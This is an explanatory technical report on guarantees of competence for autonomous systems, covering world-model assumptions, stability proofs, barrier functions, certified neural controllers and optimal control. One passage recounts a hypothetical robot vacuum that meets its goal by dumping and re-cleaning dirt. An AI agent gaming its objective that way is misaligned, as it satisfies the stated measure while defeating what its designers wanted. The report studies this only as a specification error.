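# Guarantees of competence for autonomous systems: what an accurate world model lets us prove, and when the proof stops applying

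## What a guarantee of competence is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for a time without a person directing each step. Warehouse robots, driverless cars, drones and software agents are examples. For some of these systems, engineers can prove that the system will settle where it should, that no other design would do better, or that it will learn quickly enough. A theorem of this kind, about how well a system will do its job, is a competency guarantee. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering physical processes, has produced such theorems since the nineteenth century, and computer scientists began proving programs correct in the 1960s. All of these theorems have premises about the system's surroundings. If a premise is false, the theorem is still true as mathematics, but it no longer implies anything about the actual system.

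### States, actions, feedback and models

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layout of a driverless car. Perception software combines readings from cameras, radar, laser ranging and satellite positioning into an estimate of where the car is and what surrounds it. A planner computes a path from that estimate, and a control component sends commands to the brake, throttle and steering to keep the car on the path. Then the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats.

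In control theory, the state is the list of quantities that determine what can happen next, such as position, heading and speed. An action is anything the system can do to change the state. The controller is the rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns such a rule by trial and error, researchers call it a policy. Feedback means the controller uses fresh measurements, so each action responds to the result of the one before. A blindfolded driver following a memorised plan has no feedback, because the driver can't see where each turn of the wheel has taken the car.

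A world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Designers use it to choose the controller, and some systems also carry one on board for planning. Every world model leaves things out. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) gives the example of traffic lights that detect waiting cars through metal sensors under the road. Their model of traffic leaves out bicycles, which contain too little iron to trip the sensor.

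A very small example will serve for most of what follows. A car is trying to keep to the middle of its lane. Let x(t) be its sideways distance from the middle at time step t, and let u(t) be the steering correction at that step. The error then changes according to

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t)

The factor 1.2 means that if nobody steers, the error grows by a fifth at each step. The number b stands for grip, meaning how much sideways movement a given steering correction produces. On a dry road b = 1, and on a slippery one it is smaller. The controller is

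u(t) = −0.79 x(t)

which steers against the error by 0.79 times its size. Here x is the state and u the action, the controller works by feedback because it computes u from the current x, and the world model is the first equation with b set to 1. A real car needs many more state variables, but one is enough to show how a guarantee works and how it lapses.

### Assumptions and requirements

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the car, φ might be "the sideways error follows the equation above with b = 1" and ψ might be "the error shrinks towards zero".

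The most important requirements here are stability, optimality and efficiency. A system is stable if it stays near its target when started close enough to it, and returns after a disturbance. It is optimal if no other policy in a stated class scores better on a stated measure. It is efficient if it reaches a stated level of performance using no more than a stated amount of data or computation. Engineers also prove safety, meaning that the system never enters a forbidden state, such as driving in the oncoming lane.

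Russell and colleagues note that an agent with a valid proof can still turn out badly in two ways. One is that the assumption φ is false in the real world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The officials who met to assess the threat disbelieved the alarm, partly because the system was new and partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference, because it would have relied on the designers' model of the sky, which left out the moon.

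The other way is that ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will meet the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Smith describes a program that must find two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The project behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, warns that proofs establish what was stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

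The two failures can combine, since behaviour that satisfies ψ may be harmless while φ holds and harmful once it does not, but they need different remedies. A wrong requirement is a mistake about what people want. Russell and colleagues observe that no proof can rule it out, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Measurement can sometimes expose a false assumption, which is a mistake about the world. From here on, this report deals with false assumptions.

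### From the model to the machine

A proof about a controller is reasoning about equations, so provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write. Smith drew the program, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Proofs connect the program to the model, but Smith wrote in 1985 that there was no theory of the link between the model and the world.

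Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, do not supply that theory, but they do say exactly where it would have to go. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machinery. They describe a deployment by four things: the real system w, the environment e that it meets in operation, the model m, and the design-time material d, such as training data and calibration logs. An abstract guarantee is a property of m and d alone, which a theorem or a model-checking program can establish at a desk. An operational guarantee is a statement about w and e that observation could refute. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, and it has to be the kind of condition that can be true and can be false. The rule for passing from one guarantee to the other is then:

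if (m, d) satisfies the abstract guarantee, and (w, e, m, d) satisfies A, then (w, e) satisfies the operational guarantee.

In the steering example, m is the equation with b = 1, d is the log of test drives that engineers used to estimate the numbers, w is the car and e is today's road. The abstract guarantee is that x shrinks to zero in the equation, while the operational guarantee is that this car returns to the middle of this lane. A is the claim that the car on this road moves as the equation predicts.

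Logically, the rule is close to a definition, because it holds whenever A is strong enough to make it hold. The difficulty is finding an A that is both strong enough and checkable. "The environment behaves reasonably" can't be checked, and Li and colleagues left statements of that kind out of their data because nothing could count as violating them. "b = 1 exactly" fails because no road satisfies it to the last decimal, so workable assumptions include a margin.

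When A is false, the operational guarantee no longer applies, but the system may still work. One reason, as *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (in the newsletter Computer Things, 2025) explains, is that people sometimes add an assumption only because it makes the proof easier, not because the behaviour depends on it. For example, a text-alignment routine may work on every alphabet although its author proved it only for plain English characters. So when an assumption is broken, someone has to find out by other means whether the system still works.

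Verified software gives some evidence about where assumptions break, because people can list the assumptions and then check them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months searching three such systems for faults. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of code between the verified part and the operating system or network, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. In one case, the proof assumed that a single system call would return a client's whole request, but sometimes the call returned only half, and the server crashed. In another, the verified code was correct only if the network never lost packets, but the servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose them.

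A more recent case is similar. AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib, together with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how another AI agent tested it on about 105 million malformed or random inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. One serious fault was in the runtime system of Lean, the proof language. The correctness of that runtime is an assumption behind every Lean proof, so this is a false φ. A second fault was in a file parser that nobody had specified or verified, which is nearer to a missing ψ. In both studies the proofs held up well where they applied, and the faults were outside what had been proved.

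The assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The project thinks it could in principle prove much of this, but says that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate those by other means. For example, no proof covers a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Still, a short, explicit list of assumptions is much easier to check than many thousands of lines of code.

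For robots the list is harder to write. Russell and colleagues see this as perhaps the main difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI systems, because a programmer proves things relative to a fixed, known machine, while a robot's designer knows the robot's environment only in part. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, add that such environments evolve and may change abruptly, so an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and is not permanent. Simulation does not remove the problem, because a simulator is itself a model. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Engineers had formalised 20 requirements for it, but trials on a physical testbed exposed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory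 in simulation.

### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues also reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (checking systems while they operate). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and tagged each by type, using more than one tag where needed.

Assumptions about the model account for 53.8% of the 637 assumption tags. Most of these concern how the researchers simplified the system (35.5% of all tags) or how faithful the model is to the real machine (14.3%). The remaining 4% or so are specific to neural networks, such as a limit on how sharply a network's output may change with its input. Sensing and perception together account for 8.5%. Perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees, which is odd because a car that fails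 to detect a pedestrian is unsafe however well it steers. Such assumptions can be stated explicitly, as in one surveyed paper that proves safety on the condition that no more than a given number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length.

Safety accounts for 27% of the 496 guarantee tags, feasibility (that some valid course of action exists) for 19%, and performance, which includes optimality, for 18%. Stability accounts for only 3%, but this is probably weak evidence about engineering practice. Li and colleagues warn that few stability papers entered the sample, and that small categories may reflect the sampling more than the field's priorities. They selected papers with explicit guarantees and coded them by hand, and they concede that the broad "simplification" tag may include some assumptions about sensors or networks. Page limits may also have led researchers to leave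 out assumptions they had checked. Even so, papers often don't state the conditions on cameras and networks that a reader would need to judge whether a guarantee applies to a particular robot.

### A proof and a good record

Most people who trust a machine do so because it has worked, without ever having seen a proof about it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people normally report to the police, against 4.06 for humans. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars' crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in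 San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

This is good evidence of competence in the conditions where the cars drove, which were mostly city streets, often slow ones. Jacobs notes that they did not include highways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California took Waymo's cars off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The ban does not contradict the institute's figures, because they include no freeway miles.

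A proof covers every case that satisfies φ, including those nobody has tried. This matters for faults that appear only in rare combinations of conditions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with three components: a path planner, a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path towards an obstacle. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car drift wide, and the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component worked in isolation, and road tests would reveal the fault only if they included a similar turn at a similar speed.

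People who rely on a track record also assume, though they seldom write it down, that future miles will resemble those already driven. Li and colleagues list this condition, which they call "no distribution shift", among the assumptions behind formal guarantees that rest on data. Smith thought that nobody would accept a program without trying it where it would be used, and that a proof was at best added insurance. Smith was worried about missile defence, where no such trial was possible.

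## Stability and what it promises

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in. In the steering example it is x = 0, the middle of the lane, because at zero error the controller makes no correction and the model keeps the error at zero. Stability concerns what happens when the system starts near an equilibrium. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the theory in his 1892 thesis. Engineers mostly ignored it until the Cold War, when they needed it for aerospace guidance systems whose equations other methods couldn't handle.

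### Four definitions

Write |x| for the distance between the state and the equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

For any tolerance, say 10 cm, the designer must be able to give a starting distance small enough that the error never exceeds that tolerance. The error doesn't have to shrink to zero, so a car that starts 5 cm off the middle and stays 5 cm off forever meets this definition.

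Asymptotic stability adds the return. The equilibrium must be stable, and there must be some δ > 0 such that

|x(0)| < δ implies x(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Both halves are necessary, because some systems always come back but make a long excursion first, however close to the equilibrium they start.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system gets back:

R = { x(0) : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ }.

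In the steering model, R is the whole line only because the model doesn't limit the steering. Suppose the correction u can't exceed 0.5 in either direction. Far from the middle, the controller then steers as hard as it can, and the error becomes 1.2x − 0.5, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2.5. So R is now the set |x| < 2.5, and a car that starts 3 m out drifts away even at maximum steering. If grip falls to b = 0.5, R shrinks to |x| < 1.25. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable in both cases, so a claim of stability is of little practical use unless it also specifies the region.

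Input-to-state stability deals with outside disturbances. Let w(t) be a sideways push at step t, such as a gust of wind, which adds to the error. The system is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |w|),

where β fades to zero as time passes and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The effect of a bad start wears off, and what remains is no larger than the disturbances can account for. For the steering model with b = 1 and no steering limit, the bound is 0.41^t |x(0)| + 1.69 max |w|, so gusts of up to 10 cm per step eventually leave the car within about 17 cm of the middle. Ice is a different kind of trouble. Compared with a dry road, a road with b = 0.2 acts like a push of 0.632 x(t), which grows with the error, so no fixed limit on w covers it.

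### Lyapunov's method

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and one can know this without calculating its path. Lyapunov saw that the same argument works with any quantity that behaves like energy, whether or not it has a physical meaning. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give the conditions for systems that move in steps. If f(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, a Lyapunov function V must satisfy

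- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

These conditions imply convergence. V falls at every step and can't go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose the limit were positive. The state would then stay forever in a band some distance from the equilibrium. If V and f are continuous and the band is bounded, the decrease in V per step has a positive minimum in that band. Enough decreases of at least that size would take V below zero, which is impossible. So the limit is zero, and since V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state approaches the equilibrium. This proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion. For systems that move continuously, the third condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where f(x) is now the velocity of the state, so that V falls along the direction of motion.

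For the car, take V = x². After one step at b = 1,

V(x(t+1)) = (1.2 − 0.79)² x(t)² = 0.1681 V(x(t)).

V falls by about 83% at each step, so the error shrinks to 0.41 times its previous size. A car that starts 1 m from the middle is 41 cm away after one step and about 1 cm away after five.

The same calculation shows which values of b keep the system stable. The error is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.79b at each step, and V falls exactly when this factor lies between −1 and 1. So b must lie between about 0.253 and 2.785.

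| Grip b | Factor per step | What the error does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.042 | grows, doubling in about 17 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.805 | shrinks slowly |
| 1 | 0.41 | shrinks fast |
| 2.5 | −0.775 | shrinks, but changes sides at every step |
| 3 | −1.17 | grows, changing sides at every step |

On ice, at b = 0.2, the controller slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Without steering, the error would double in about four steps. The gain of 0.79, which minimises a certain running cost at b = 1, happens to leave a wide margin for changes in grip. But the range holds only if nothing except grip differs from the model and each correction acts without delay.

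Finding V was easy here because the system is linear, and a quadratic V always works for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) notes that theorems guarantee a suitable V exists if the system has certain stability properties, but usually don't show how to construct it. Polynomials are the obvious candidates, but they can fail even for simple equations. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, where the dot means rate of change. Every trajectory ends at zero, yet no polynomial V proves it. So an engineer who fails to find a Lyapunov function has learned little about whether the system is stable.

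Often an engineer can show that V decreases inside some box X of states, but not outside it. A trajectory that starts in X might then step outside, where the proof doesn't apply. To rule this out, Ledesma Martin and Pauli take a larger box that contains every state reachable from X in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the gap between the two boxes, and suppose the system starts in X with V < c, for some c < c*. After one step V is lower still, so the new state can't be in the gap, where V is at least c*, and must be in X. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system stays in the part of X where V < c, and it converges. The certified region of attraction is therefore this part of X, not the whole box.

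### Stable but unsafe, or stable in the wrong place

A stable system can do damage on its way to the equilibrium. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not ensure safety, because the system may stray arbitrarily far before it comes back. Suppose the car is returning from the hard shoulder, 1 m to the right of the middle, and enters the oncoming lane if it goes more than 0.6 m to the left (x < −0.6). If b = 2.5, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, but after one step the car is at x = −0.775, in the oncoming lane.

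Engineers prove safety with a barrier function, a function h that is negative at every forbidden state and non-negative at the states they count as safe. They show that for some α between 0 and 1

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x(t))

whenever h(x(t)) ≥ 0. If h starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, so the system never enters the forbidden set. For the car, take h(x) = x + 0.6. At b = 1 the next value of h is 0.41h + 0.354, and the condition holds with α = 0.59. At b = 2.5 it fails for any car more than about 0.77 m to the right. Safety doesn't imply stability either, since a car that weaves between the lines for ever never enters the oncoming lane and never settles. A Lyapunov function can sometimes do both jobs. If the system starts in a certified set V < c and every forbidden state lies outside that set, it is also safe.

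A system can also settle at the wrong point. If the car's camera places the car 30 cm too far to the right, the controller computes u = −0.79(x + 0.3), and at b = 1 the car converges to a point 40 cm left of the middle. That point also has a Lyapunov function, (x + 0.40)², which falls just as fast as before. The dynamics match the model exactly, and only the assumption about the sensor is false.

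### Stability for controllers that plan

Model predictive control is a method in which the controller replans at every step. It uses the world model to find the N actions that minimise

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + F(x_N),

where ℓ is the cost of a single step and F, the terminal cost, is a charge for where the plan ends. The controller carries out the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

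Planning alone does not make the system stable. With horizon N = 1, stage cost ℓ = x² + u² and no terminal cost, steering adds u² now but reduces x² only after the plan has ended. The optimal plan is therefore never to steer, and the car drifts out of its lane.

The usual remedy is to require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple backup controller is known to work. The backup controller must keep the state inside the set without exceeding the steering limit, and the terminal cost F must fall at each step by at least the cost of that step. For the car with steering limited to 0.5, the set |x| ≤ 0.6, the backup rule u = −0.79x and F = 2x² satisfy both conditions. Under this rule, F falls by 1.66x² per step, which is more than the step cost of 1.62x².

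Suppose the controller has found its best plan and carried out the first action. If the model is right, the car is where the model predicted. The other N − 1 actions are still available, and the backup controller can supply one more at the end. This patched plan has a lower cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken, because the fall in F offsets the cost of the extra step. The new best plan costs no more than the patched one, so the cost of the best plan falls at every step and is a Lyapunov function. The region of attraction includes every state from which the car can reach the terminal set in N steps. With N = 5 that means up to about 1.74 m from the middle, and longer plans extend it towards the limit of 2.5 m.

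The proof requires only that the solver do no worse than the patched plan. This is useful when the world model is a neural network, because gradient descent on such a planning problem is fast but typically finds only a local minimum, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The proof also requires the car to be where the plan expected it. On a slipperier road, the car may be too far out to reach the terminal set, and then the planning problem has no solution.

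### Certificates for neural-network controllers

Engineers increasingly train neural networks as controllers, and nobody can write down a Lyapunov function for such a controller by inspection. Instead, engineers now train a second network to serve as V and then check it by computer.

Chang and colleagues first presented their version in 2019. It has a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the controller and V together by gradient descent, to reduce the average over sampled states of

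max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x)) + V(0)²,

which is zero when no sampled state violates a condition. Since violations could still lie between the samples, the falsifier, a constraint solver called dReal, searches the whole region except a tiny ball around the target. The solver may report violations that aren't real, but it never misses a real one. Whatever it finds goes into the training data, and the loop ends when it finds nothing. For an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables (angle and angular speed), the resulting V was valid within a radius of 6. An older method based on polynomials gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2.

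But Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the method mishandled the control value needed to hold the system at its target. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the guarantee of convergence was unsound. Their own network outputs the right value at the target by construction.

Newer work often replaces dReal with alpha-beta-CROWN, a program for proving inequalities about neural networks. To show that V(x) − V(f(x)) is positive throughout a box of states, it computes a linear function that is guaranteed to lie below this expression. If the linear function is positive everywhere in the box, the inequality is proved there. If not, the program splits the box and repeats the process on the pieces, where the bounds are tighter. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues' tutorial on the program, a graphics processor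 can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The program can also check barrier functions, which likewise require proving an inequality over a region.

The check always has trouble near the equilibrium, where the decrease in V approaches zero and even a tiny error in the bound is too large. Researchers therefore exclude a small neighbourhood around the equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that checking the remaining states can establish practical stability, meaning that the system gets close and stays close, but not asymptotic stability. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within 10⁻⁶ of the target, a distance that hardly matters for a physical machine, compared with roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ for the other tools they tested.

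Their method also divides the work differently, because it builds V from units that are linear on either side of a threshold. V is therefore made of flat pieces, and the program lists them all and checks them in parallel. On each piece the slope of V is constant, and only the system's equations are nonlinear. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the verifier during training. It trains the networks to satisfy the computed bounds, and passes the boxes already split during training to the final check.

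These are some of the strongest results. The region sizes are volumes in state space, and their units differ between machines, so only the two cart-pole figures can be compared with each other.

| System | State variables | Certified region | Time for final check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, in discrete steps | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 seconds | Shi and colleagues |
| Cart-pole, continuous | 4 | about 306 | 21 hours | Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) |
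| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | V falls throughout a box of ±0.39 in each variable | 143 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Drone in a vertical plane, state known | 6 | 54.4 | 49 seconds | Shi and colleagues |
| The same drone, state estimated | 8 | 0.0000011 | 0.8 hours | Shi and colleagues |

The times leave out training, which took an hour and a half for the six-variable drone. The robot arm took 53 minutes in all. Its box is not itself a region of attraction, because a trajectory that starts near the edge may leave. For the six-variable drone, Shi and colleagues certified a region that is about 1% of the box of states they considered.

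In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) verified systems with up to ten variables for a related property called contraction, which means that any two trajectories draw together at an exponential rate. They trained and verified a controller for a ten-variable drone model in under ten minutes. But contraction in a region does not by itself keep the drone inside that region, so the result is not directly comparable with those in the table.

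More variables generally mean many more boxes. Shi and colleagues' verifier checked 154 million for the six-variable drone and 2.7 billion for the eight-variable one. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking their patchwork kind of V is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. But more variables don't always take longer. Their program took 77 seconds, including training, to certify a ten-variable epidemic model with no controller, far less than it needed for the four-variable arm.

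Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had no proof for a drone moving in three dimensions, which has twelve state variables. They simulated more than a million trajectories from the estimated region, and all converged. But longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

### What these proofs assume

Nearly all of these results assume that the equations of motion are known exactly. Shi and colleagues state this explicitly, as do Ledesma Martin and Pauli. Wei and colleagues list several earlier methods that make the same assumption and allow for no disturbances. They instead add an unknown disturbance to the equations, with a known limit on its size that may depend on the state. They then prove a property close to input-to-state stability: from any start in a certain region, the state comes within a fixed distance of the target after some time and stays there. The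 limit on the disturbance is still an assumption and has to be obtained from measurements.

Sometimes the equations are themselves a trained network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a stability benchmark that replaces a drone's dynamics with a small network trained to approximate them, because the network is easier to verify. A proof for that benchmark applies to the network and not necessarily to the drone. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to narrow the gap between the learned model and the real system, by including bounds on the learning error in what the solver checks. The guarantee for the real system then depends on those bounds being correct.

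Most of the controllers receive the exact state, but the controller for the eight-variable drone receives only certain measurements and estimates the rest. The proof treats the estimation errors as extra state variables. For this drone, Shi and colleagues certified only about 0.1% of the box they considered, and that box was far smaller than the one for the drone with a known state. None of these controllers uses camera images, so the proofs would not cover an error like the 30 cm camera offset.

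## Optimality relative to a model

In the steering model with b = 1, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 brings the car back to the middle of its lane. Unlike a proof of stability, a proof of optimality helps an engineer choose among these gains.

### Markov decision processes

The standard setting for such proofs is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. These probabilities are the world model. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that affects what happens next. Reinforcement learning usually uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

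A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a cost t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as the same cost now. The value function of a policy π gives the expected total discounted cost from each starting state s₀ = s:

J_π(s) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ].

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a lower value in any state. The lowest values, written J*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

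J*(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) J*(s′) ].

In words, the lowest total cost from state s comes from choosing a first action that minimises the sum of its immediate cost and the discounted cost of acting optimally afterwards. A policy that always chooses such an action is optimal.

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry boxes fast at no cost, or slowly at a cost of 1 per step. At the fast speed it drops its box with probability 0.2 per step, and picking the box up takes one step and costs 10. With γ = 0.9, going slowly is optimal, because always going slowly has a total cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while always going fast has an expected cost of about 15.3.

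Value iteration finds J* by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, and repeating with the result as the next guess. For the robot carrying a box, the first four sweeps from a guess of zero give 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and the values rise towards 10.

This always works when γ is below 1. If the current guess is wrong by at most e in every state, then the sum in the equation, which is an average of guesses, is also wrong by at most e, and multiplying by γ reduces that to γe. The cost c is exact, so the bracket is off by at most γe for every action, and so is its minimum. Each sweep multiplies the bound on the error by γ, so after n sweeps the error is at most γⁿe. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps reduce the largest error to less than a tenth of e.

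If an engineer stops at an estimate within e of J* and uses the policy that looks best under that estimate, the policy is at most 2γe/(1 − γ) worse than the optimum, or 18e for γ = 0.9. Computers have checked this theory down to the axioms. *CertRL* (2020) proves in Coq that value iteration converges, and *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) adds a proof that it comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. Both proofs take the probabilities p as given.

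### The best gain for the car

Control theory and reinforcement learning both rest on value functions and Bellman recursions, as Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out. The steering problem shows the connection. Let each step cost x² + u², with no discounting, and guess that J*(x) = Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation becomes

Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² ].

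Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2P/(1 + P) · x. Putting this back and dividing by x² gives

P = 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P),

which is the Riccati equation for this problem. It simplifies to P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0, whose positive root is about 1.95. The gain is then 1.2 × 1.95/2.95, or about 0.79. This is where the steering rule u = −0.79x comes from. Engineers call it a linear quadratic regulator, because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. With several state variables, P is a matrix and the Riccati equation a matrix equation.

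A car that starts 1 m off the middle has a total cost of 1.95 under this rule. Gains of 0.5 and 1.2 are also stable, but each costs about a quarter more. A cleverer rule, perhaps a nonlinear one with a memory, can't improve on 1.95 either. Completing the square shows that for any x and u

x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² = Px² + (1 + P)(u + 0.79x)².

Now add this up over all time steps. The terms in P cancel between each step and the next, so the total cost is Px(0)² plus a sum of squares that is zero only if u = −0.79x throughout. (If the car never comes back, the cancellation fails, but then the cost is infinite anyway.)

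### Optimal but unstable

The Bellman equation gives a second proof that the regulator is stable. Under the optimal policy, J*(x(t+1)) = J*(x(t)) − x(t)² − u(t)², so J* falls at every step and is a Lyapunov function. The proof requires that some controller can stabilise the system, that any drift away from the target shows up in the cost, and that there is no discounting. If the cost includes only steering, for example, the optimal policy is never to steer, which has zero cost but lets the car leave the road.

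With discounting, the equation becomes

J*(x(t+1)) = [ J*(x(t)) − x(t)² − u(t)² ] / γ,

and dividing by γ can make the right-hand side larger than J*(x(t)). For the car, the optimal controller is stable only if γ is above about 0.16. At γ = 0.1 the optimal gain is 0.12 and the error grows by almost 8% per step, because most of the growth comes at times that hardly count. Discount factors this small are unusual, but the threshold depends on the costs. If steering costs 100 times as much, it rises to 0.8.

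*Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an odder example, with two state variables. The system is stable without control, but the optimal controller makes it unstable when the discount factor γ is between 0.02 and 0.12. Above 0.12 it is stable again. Stability always holds when γ is close enough to 1, but the known tests for how close it must be are cautious. In this example, an earlier test guarantees stability only from 0.97 upwards, while the paper's own test does so from 0.30. The paper also shows how to compute a stabilising controller with near-optimal cost. For nonlinear systems with random disturbances, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property, recurrence, which means that the system keeps returning to a neighbourhood of its target.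 This result also requires a large enough discount factor.

### Steering by an estimate

So far the controller has received the exact state. Suppose instead that the car's camera gives y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v is random error, and that random gusts push the car sideways. The error and the push are each independent from step to step and follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm.

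The best estimate of x in this setting comes from a Kalman filter, which mixes a prediction from the model with the new measurement:

prediction = 1.2 x̂(t−1) + u(t−1)

x̂(t) = prediction + 0.66 (y(t) − prediction).

The weight 0.66 minimises the average squared error. The estimate is then typically off by about 8 cm, less than with the camera alone. The separation principle, a theorem, implies that u = −0.79 x̂ is optimal with this estimate. An engineer can therefore design the filter without knowing the costs and the regulator without knowing the noise, and the combination is still the best possible.

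This follows from the completed square. Write x = x̂ + e, where e is the estimation error. Since e is uncorrelated with everything the controller has received, the average of (u + 0.79x)² equals the average of (u + 0.79x̂)² plus 0.79² times the average of e². Steering can't change e, because the filter already accounts for the known effect of every steering action. So the controller does best by making the first term zero. The second term remains because sensing is imperfect, and with these noise levels it raises the average running cost by about 63%.

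Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, found that early continuous-time proofs often assumed without proof that steering can't change e, although a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract more information from the data than a linear one. The difficulty doesn't arise in discrete time. For continuous time, they prove the separation principle for feedback laws under which the loop has exactly one solution for every possible noise path.

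The principle also fails if actions affect what the sensors reveal. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) examines one such case, in which the sensor reading depends on the state multiplied by the action. The filter's predictions also rely on the model, which can make the combined controller much more fragile than the regulator alone.

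### Model, cost and class of policies

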